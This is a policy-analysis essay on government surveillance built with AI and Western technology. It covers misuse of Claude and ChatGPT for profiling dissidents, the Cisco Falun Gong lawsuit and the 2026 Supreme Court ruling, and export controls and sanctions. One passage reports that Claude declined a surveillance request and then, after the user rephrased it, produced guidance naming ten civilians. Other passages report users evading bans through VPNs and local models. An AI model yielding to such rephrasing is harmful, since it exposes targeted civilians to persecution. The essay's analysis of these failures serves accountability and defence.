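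In other cases, Claude helped choose the targets. An Iranian unit had it analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and then selected 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Users in China had it score posts for political sensitivity and flag people for possible "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Officials used the IJOP in a similar way, but it checked for behaviour such as buying petrol for somebody else's car, while a language model can read what people have written. An office in China that collects intelligence on religious affairs once needed many teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant it was producing thousands of investigations a month.

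Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI is making surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. He may be right about the groups, since the operations mostly targeted familiar ones such as Tibetans, Falun Gong followers and Iranian exiles. But a government that can afford thousands of investigations a month will investigate people it would previously have ignored.

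One of the accounts Anthropic banned apparently belonged to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which seems to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, or to someone working for it. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. S2T was evidently building a product to profile people in Iran and the Gulf, so profiling them would have been the product's intended use, even though it breached the contract with Anthropic. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages on real targets.

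### What the terms forbid, and what they can stop

Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids non-consensual surveillance and profiling, as well as using Claude to violate people's civil liberties and human rights. These prohibitions cover building files on activists, journalists and dissidents. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China. Under these policies, all of these operations were misuse. Both companies banned the accounts they describe, which is stronger evidence of their intent than an unenforced clause would be.

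The Chinese users got around the ban on access from China by connecting through VPNs. Refusals also failed at times. anoni.net describes a case in which Claude declined to write a surveillance report, then produced guidance naming ten civilians after the user rephrased the request. The Citizen Lab researchers suggest looking for combinations of tasks instead of suspicious words. Someone who monitors people's social media, works out where they live, infers their politics and lists their weaknesses is probably surveilling them, even if each request looks harmless.

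Even a correct refusal may not stop an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign was propaganda rather than surveillance, but the user also described AI being used for monitoring and profiling, and claimed that teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. Account bans have limits too. According to Axios, Mali's government ended up running its interception platform locally with other models, so Anthropic could not switch it off.

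The developer of a model that anyone can download is in much the same position as a chip maker. The developer may forbid surveillance in the licence, but it cannot see what users ask the model or withdraw copies they already have. Two language models with nearly identical abilities can therefore give opposite results on the test's last line of evidence, depending only on whose computer they run on.

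This creates a dilemma for developers that enforce their rules. Klein said some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. A ban makes the work slower or worse for a while, which may be enough to protect some people, but the company can no longer see what the users are doing. Outsiders know about the proposed Uyghur warning system only because someone described it to an AI service whose owner was monitoring use. However, a company that kept serving such users in order to observe them would be helping to build the system.

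OpenAI and Anthropic each chose which cases to publish, and neither can report cases it failed to notice. OpenAI called its 2025 cases a "limited snapshot" and thought they reflected individual users more than official adoption. Less than a year later, Anthropic described a Chinese state security bureau that had used Claude to write an internal manual on AI surveillance. Governments may have adopted the technology quickly in between, or the two companies may have caught different users. As of 8 November 2026, anoni.net had found no public response from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI to the Citizen Lab researchers' recommendations, which include a standard way of reporting such cases.

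The researchers also want developers to warn the people governments have targeted. Google and Apple already notify their own users of attacks by states. But a Uyghur journalist whose posts someone pasted into Claude may never have had an Anthropic account, so the company may have no way to contact them. The researchers suggest warning whole communities instead, in languages they can read.

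## Can sellers be held liable, or sales be stopped?

OpenAI and Anthropic can close a customer's account, but they alone decide when to do it, and a company that sells software outright may have no account to close. Courts and governments have stronger powers. A court can make a seller compensate the people its product harmed, and a government can block a sale.

The best-known attempt to win compensation is a suit against Cisco by followers of Falun Gong. In June 2026, 15 years after they sued, the US Supreme Court threw out their main claims before any court had heard evidence.

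### What the plaintiffs alleged

The Chinese Communist Party began a campaign against Falun Gong in 1999 and created a body called Office 610 to run it. In May 2011, followers sued Cisco, its chief executive, John Chambers, and Fredy Cheung, a vice-president of its Chinese subsidiary, in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, thirteen Chinese nationals and one American, say that police found them through the Golden Shield and that officials then detained and tortured them, or relatives who have since died or disappeared.

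The plaintiffs allege that Cisco helped the police identify Falun Gong followers, not merely that it sold routers which the police misused. In their account, as set out in the appeal ruling *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (Berzon and Christen, 2023), the police chose Cisco in 2001 to submit a design for a national security network. Its engineers in San Jose then allegedly built a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity typical of Falun Gong followers, which let the system identify individual users. Cisco allegedly added new signatures in regular software upgrades and trained Office 610's agents. The databases allegedly held a "lifetime" profile of each follower, including information from interrogations.

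If this account is true, Cisco built part of the system for persecution, because ordinary police work has no use for a library of Falun Gong signatures. But the account has never been tested at trial. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy. The descriptions of Cisco's conduct in all three courts' rulings are therefore allegations, which Cisco disputes. Cisco's 2008 presentation on finding Falun Gong web pages supports part of the account, but not the claims about interrogation records.

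### Two statutes, from 1789 and 1991

The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in US federal court over a tort, such as an assault, that violated international law or an American treaty. Congress passed it after someone assaulted a French diplomat in Philadelphia and no national court could hear the case. Few people used the statute until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a suit over torture abroad.

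The Alien Tort Statute gives courts the power to hear a case but does not give anyone a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said judges could occasionally create that right themselves. The international rule behind the suit had to be as definite and widely accepted as the three offences lawyers would have had in mind when the statute was passed in 1789: violating a promise of safe passage, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. Judges also had to consider whether allowing the suit was wise, particularly for foreign relations.

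The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does contain a right to sue, and Americans can use it too. But it covers only torture and extrajudicial killing under a foreign government's authority, and only an "individual", not a company, can be liable. Charles Lee, the American plaintiff, therefore sued Chambers and Cheung under it.

### Dismissed in 2014, revived in 2023

In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc*, the trial judge dismissed the suit partly because the torture had taken place in China (Davila, 2014). The Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that the 1789 Alien Tort Statute does not apply to events abroad unless they "touch and concern" the United States with enough force. Davila held that designing the system in San Jose did not meet that test.

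Davila also found that the complaint did not show that Cisco had the required knowledge. Even if the company knew that police would use the Golden Shield to arrest Falun Gong followers, he reasoned, it might not have known that officials would torture them afterwards. He also rejected the plaintiffs' claim under an American law against selling devices for secretly intercepting communications, because the law exempts communications providers acting in the normal course of business.

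In 2023 an appeals panel revived the claims against Cisco under the 1789 statute and Lee's claim against the executives. It held that the engineers' alleged work in California was enough of a link to the United States. If the allegations are true, Cisco very likely knew that the people arrested risked torture. The State Department had reported the torture every year since 1999, shareholders had proposed resolutions about abuses in seven years between 2002 and 2010, and consultants hired by Cisco had allegedly sent it news reports on the subject.

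Cisco argued that police could have used its tools lawfully. The panel replied that a harmless product can still help someone commit a crime, and cited an international tribunal's remark about satellite phones in the case of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president. This part of the ruling would have worried makers of general-purpose components most. But the plaintiffs would still have had to show that the seller knew about the abuse and that its product had a substantial effect on it. That would be difficult with a chip that reached the police through two distributors.

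### Knowing and intending

American courts disagree about what a seller must have known or intended to be liable for aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a wrong. Some require only that the seller knew its product would help the buyer commit the abuse, or very probably would, while others require that the seller acted for the purpose of helping the buyer commit it.

Suppose a sales manager supplies face-matching software to a police force that he knows tortures protesters. He disapproves of torture and wants only his commission. He is liable if the court requires only knowledge, but probably not if it requires purpose. Most companies that sell to repressive governments are in the same position. Emails and news reports can prove that a company knew about torture, but very few companies want anyone tortured, so nearly all of them would escape liability under a strict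 purpose standard.

After the Second World War, a British tribunal convicted the owner of a chemical company and his assistant of supplying Zyklon B to the SS. They knew the SS was using the chemical, a delousing agent, to kill people. Another tribunal acquitted the defendants in a similar case because the evidence did not show that they knew. The argument for requiring purpose rather than knowledge comes mainly from the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which refers to help given "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Two American appeals courts have followed it. The Cisco panel required only knowledge, because the treaty's wording was a political compromise and its drafters had not meant it to restate general international law.

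The state of mind a court requires of the seller can decide a case. Berzon and Christen describe a suit alleging that IBM designed hardware and software in the United States for apartheid South Africa's identity documents. The appeals court in New York accepted that such design work could connect a case to the United States, but rejected the claim because the complaint did not show that IBM had the required state of mind. A court that required only knowledge might have let the suit proceed.

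The two standards differ less when a company customises its product, because a company that writes software to find members of a banned religion can hardly describe finding them as a side effect. The Cisco panel thought the allegations would probably have shown purpose as well, because Cisco had allegedly tailored its product to the campaign against Falun Gong to win the contracts.

Cisco asked the Supreme Court to decide whether aiding and abetting requires purpose or only knowledge. The justices did not take up that question, but agreed in January to decide whether anyone could sue for aiding and abetting at all, according to the list of questions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026). The choice between knowledge and purpose still matters to prosecutors and to courts in other countries.

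### The Supreme Court's decision

On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Cisco on the 1789 statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) goes beyond the question of aiding and abetting and holds that judges may not create any new right to sue for violations of international law. Without a right to sue for torture under the statute, victims also cannot use it to sue those who aid torture.

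Barrett's main reasons were that these suits affect foreign policy, which belongs to Congress and the president, and that only Congress should create rights to sue. The Court had become much stricter about this since 2004. Under its recent decisions, judges must refuse to create a right to sue if there is even one sound reason to think that Congress might not want a remedy. Barrett found a reason that applies to every such case, because letting people sue over international rules may have unforeseen consequences. She also pointed out that Congress had already provided a remedy in the 1991 act. *Sosa* had left open a small class of permissible cases, but Barrett wrote that "this class is a null set".

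The majority also ended Lee's claim against the executives. The 1991 act applies to someone who "subjects" another person to torture, which the majority read as causing the person to undergo it. Someone who supplies equipment is at least one step removed from causing torture. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with this result, though not with all of the reasoning. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented from the result.

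Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She saw no reason why judges could hear claims about piracy and ambassadors, which the 1789 statute does not mention, but not claims about torture or genocide. She cited legal opinions from the 1790s that accepted suits over the abduction of slaves and the plunder of a British colony. She also did not think such suits would overwhelm the courts. One study found that people had filed only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 had succeeded.

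Sotomayor observed that Congress and the State Department had repeatedly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. China had objected to an earlier case against Chinese officials but not to the Cisco suit. These are good reasons to doubt that the suit would have done much damage to foreign policy. But the US government supported Cisco and told the justices that suits for aiding and abetting always endanger foreign policy, which makes it harder for a court to conclude the opposite.

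Barrett's reliance on the 1991 act is less convincing. The act does not cover companies, forced labour or arbitrary detention, so it does very little to replace what the plaintiffs lost. Barrett might answer that Congress chose those limits and can change them.

### Which claims are left

Foreigners can still sue under the 1789 statute for the three 18th-century offences, but none of these helps a protester identified by a camera. The 1991 act still covers people who torture or order torture. The ruling has already affected other cases. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II*, an appeals court has since overturned a $42 million verdict for men tortured at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

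The Cisco suit is not quite over. Davila had also dismissed the plaintiffs' state-law claims for assault, battery and false imprisonment, but in a way that allowed them to try again. They now argue that the 1789 statute at least gives federal courts the power to hear those claims. Cisco replies that they raised this argument too late, and that accepting it would bring back the kind of suit the Supreme Court had just rejected. Both sides filed briefs on 2 September, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Transnational Litigation Blog, whose author joined a brief for the plaintiffs, points out that the justices did not discuss state law. If the plaintiffs lose this argument, they may have to start again in a state court.

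Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who backed the plaintiffs, argues that it frees American companies to help repressive governments (Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*). EarthRights, which brought the first such case against an American company in 1996, says that claims under state law, foreign law and other federal statutes remain open.

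Some recent evidence supports this more hopeful view. Just Security's *Seeking Justice the Day After SCOTUS Killed the Alien Tort Statute* describes a $38 million verdict in Florida in 2024 against the fruit company Chiquita, over atrocities in Colombia, and a $20 million verdict in New York in 2025 against the bank BNP Paribas, over atrocities in Sudan. The first jury applied Colombian law and the second applied Swiss law. Both companies are appealing. These suits are expensive because the lawyers may have to master a different country's law each time.

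Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) lists American statutes on terrorism and human trafficking as other possible routes to liability. These statutes are a poor fit for most surveillance cases. The trafficking law might help a Xinjiang detainee whom officials sent to work in a factory, but not a petitioner whom police took off a train.

### Courts in other countries

Prosecutors in Europe have begun to pursue companies over abuses abroad, although the two companies described here did not sell surveillance equipment. A Paris court has found executives of the cement maker Lafarge guilty of financing the Islamic State group in Syria. In Sweden, the trial over the oil company Lundin's alleged complicity in war crimes in Sudan ended in May 2026, and a verdict was expected by the end of the year, according to Just Security.

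The closest European case concerns internet monitoring. In 2021 French investigating judges placed Amesys, a French company, under formal investigation for complicity in torture, because it had sold a monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. German prosecutors took a simpler approach in 2023, when they charged four former executives of the spyware maker FinFisher with exporting its product to Turkey without a licence. A court can convict on that charge without deciding who was tortured or what the seller wanted.

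No court is known to have held a maker of facial recognition liable for a protester's detention. Nikolay Glukhin won his case at the European Court of Human Rights against Russia, not against the companies that sold Moscow the software.

### How governments block a sale

Export controls apply to certain products, buyers or uses. The hardest problem in the Cisco suit is linking the product to a particular victim, and a government can refuse an export licence without doing that.

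| Control | What triggers it | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| US crime-control rules | The product is on a list of police equipment | Databases, servers and chips |
| US Entity List | The buyer is on a list | Goods that reach the buyer through a distributor or front company |
| EU dual-use regulation of 2021 | The product is listed, or is designed for covert surveillance and may be used for repression | Ordinary cameras, and many systems that work in the open |
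| Sanctions on a supplier | The seller is on a list | Sales at home, and licences sold earlier |

After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress barred American companies from exporting crime-control equipment to China. The rules cover items such as handcuffs and fingerprint equipment, which may explain why IBM was careful to deny illegally selling a "fingerprinting-specific" product. They did not cover the general networking equipment that the Golden Shield ran on. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, stresses that the Commerce Department's rules permitted the company's sales to Chinese police. In July 2024 the department proposed controls on facial recognition designed for mass surveillance, but it had not adopted them when President Joe Biden left office.

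The Entity List can stop exports of even ordinary products. An American company needs a licence to send almost anything to a buyer on the list, which since October 2019 has included the Xinjiang police as well as Hikvision and other suppliers. But it works only if the exporter knows who the buyer is, which is often unclear when it sells through a distributor. Sanctions on the body that runs the vocational school in Yanqi did not stop the school from ordering computers with American parts.

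The EU's regulation comes closer to controlling products by their intended use. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if its government warns it that the buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious human-rights violations. If the exporter finds such a risk through its own checks, it must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

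But the rule covers only products "specially designed" for covert surveillance using data from information and telecommunication systems. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidance, cameras filming people in public places fall outside the rule, while facial recognition that analyses stored video may fall within it. Software like Herta's is therefore hard to classify, because it runs on visible cameras in Indian railway stations but uses a watchlist that passengers cannot see.

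Cloud services are another gap, because export law developed around goods and software that cross a border, and a customer who rents computing power receives neither. Landasoft could open accounts with Amazon and Microsoft in 2018 while it was selling software to the Xinjiang police. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the government control this kind of access. Such a rule could be easier to enforce than a ban on chips, which can't be recalled after delivery, because a cloud provider can close an account at any time.

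### What did sanctions on NtechLab change?

The EU imposed sanctions on NtechLab in 2023, and the United States followed in 2024. Such sanctions freeze a company's assets and bar people in the sanctioning country from doing business with it. The sanctions on NtechLab came after most of the events that made it notorious. Moscow police had already carried out the detentions of 2021 and 2022, and the Iranian buyers already held licences with no end date.

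The sanctions seem to have done little to NtechLab's business in Russia, where police forces pay in roubles and do not need EU approval to buy. After the EU imposed the sanctions, the company's chief executive reported its spread to 60 Russian regions.

The sanctions may have hurt NtechLab more abroad, where it now claims major customers in roughly half as many countries as it reportedly served in 2022. But the two counts may not be comparable, and many Western customers would have left after the invasion of Ukraine anyway. The EU and the United States would have had much more influence over the company if they had imposed sanctions in 2019, when it was seeking partners abroad and had more Western business to lose.

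### Why the EU's AI Act does not stop exports

The EU's AI Act, which bans most live face matching by police, mainly regulates the EU's own market. It applies to suppliers that put a system on that market and to systems whose results are used there. Herta's railway system in India meets neither condition.

The ban also covers a particular use of the software, not its development. European police may still use live matching in the permitted cases, so someone must be allowed to develop it. A ban on exports would have to distinguish these uses from searching for protesters in countries where no judge reviews the watchlist. European officials could license exports only to police forces that meet similar conditions, but they would then have to check how those forces use the software after the sale.

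### The UN principles and proposals for new law

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to every company, including those that sell through distributors. A company should avoid causing or contributing to abuses. If its product is linked to an abuse only through a business partner, it should still use whatever influence it has over the partner to try to stop the abuse, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. By this standard, the maker of a Uyghur alarm contributes to the abuse, while a disk maker that learns what its distributor is doing should press the distributor to stop.

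The principles are not binding, so Dell can cite its "rigorous due diligence" without having to show anyone the results. The EU required large companies to make similar checks in a 2024 directive, which it has since scaled back. But the directive mostly concerns companies' suppliers and the distribution of their products, and does not cover what police do with a camera after buying it.

Congress could undo much of the Cisco ruling with a short amendment, since the majority based its decision on what Congress had not written. It would have to mention aiding and abetting, cover companies, state whether liability requires knowledge or purpose, and specify how much of the conduct must take place in the United States. Congress did something similar in 2016, when it allowed victims of certain terrorist attacks to sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to the attackers.

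Responses to the ruling have so far focused on existing laws. Just Security calls for more prosecutions under universal jurisdiction, which lets a country try the gravest crimes wherever they took place, and for the public support prosecutors would need to justify spending money on them. Scheffer notes that a dissent can influence Congress, but he does not propose wording for a law. A bill that Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2022 would have extended the 1789 statute to conduct abroad. That change alone would no longer help, because the plaintiffs would still need a right to sue.

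### The case against tighter rules

Judge Morgan Christen, a member of the 2023 appeals panel, praised her colleagues' analysis of complicity but would have dismissed the claims under the 1789 statute. To find Cisco liable, she reasoned, an American court would have to find that the Chinese Communist Party and police had broken international law, which could have serious consequences for already tense relations. Judge Patrick Bumatay, who wrote for six judges when the full appeals court declined to rehear the case, said such suits turn the statute "into a sword to punish foreign nations" (Daily Journal's *7 dissents as 9th Circuit revives case*). This is a serious objection to private lawsuits but a much weaker one to export controls, because the government decides when to use them and can weigh the diplomatic risks.

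Companies would also lose sales under tighter rules. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) welcomes the clarity the ruling gives multinationals operating where abuses may occur. A company that could be sued over any customer's conduct might leave a country altogether, and hospitals and schools there would lose a supplier. The desktop computers in Yanqi were ordinary consumer models, so a rule strict enough to stop that sale would stop thousands of harmless ones. A rule against custom functions for finding members of a religion or ethnic group would affect very few legitimate sales.

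The most common objection to blocking sales is that another supplier will take the order. This is largely true in China today, where police already buy mostly from domestic companies. It was probably less true in 2001. The plaintiffs allege that China could not then have built the Golden Shield's databases without Western help, and the 2023 panel thought this made Cisco's alleged assistance more significant. A refusal can also matter if it only delays the buyer. If a police force would use a system to detain 1,000 people a year and needs two years to find a substitute, a refusal spares up to 2,000 people.

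Selling can also create the replacement. If IBM had never licensed i2 to Landasoft, Landasoft might have taken longer to develop a rival.

The objection is strongest when one country acts alone. American companies made only about 13 per cent of the international surveillance-AI exports that Beraja and colleagues counted, so even a perfectly enforced American ban would not have stopped most of these deals. But the count excludes components inside other countries' products, such as the Nvidia chips that NtechLab and VisionLabs used.
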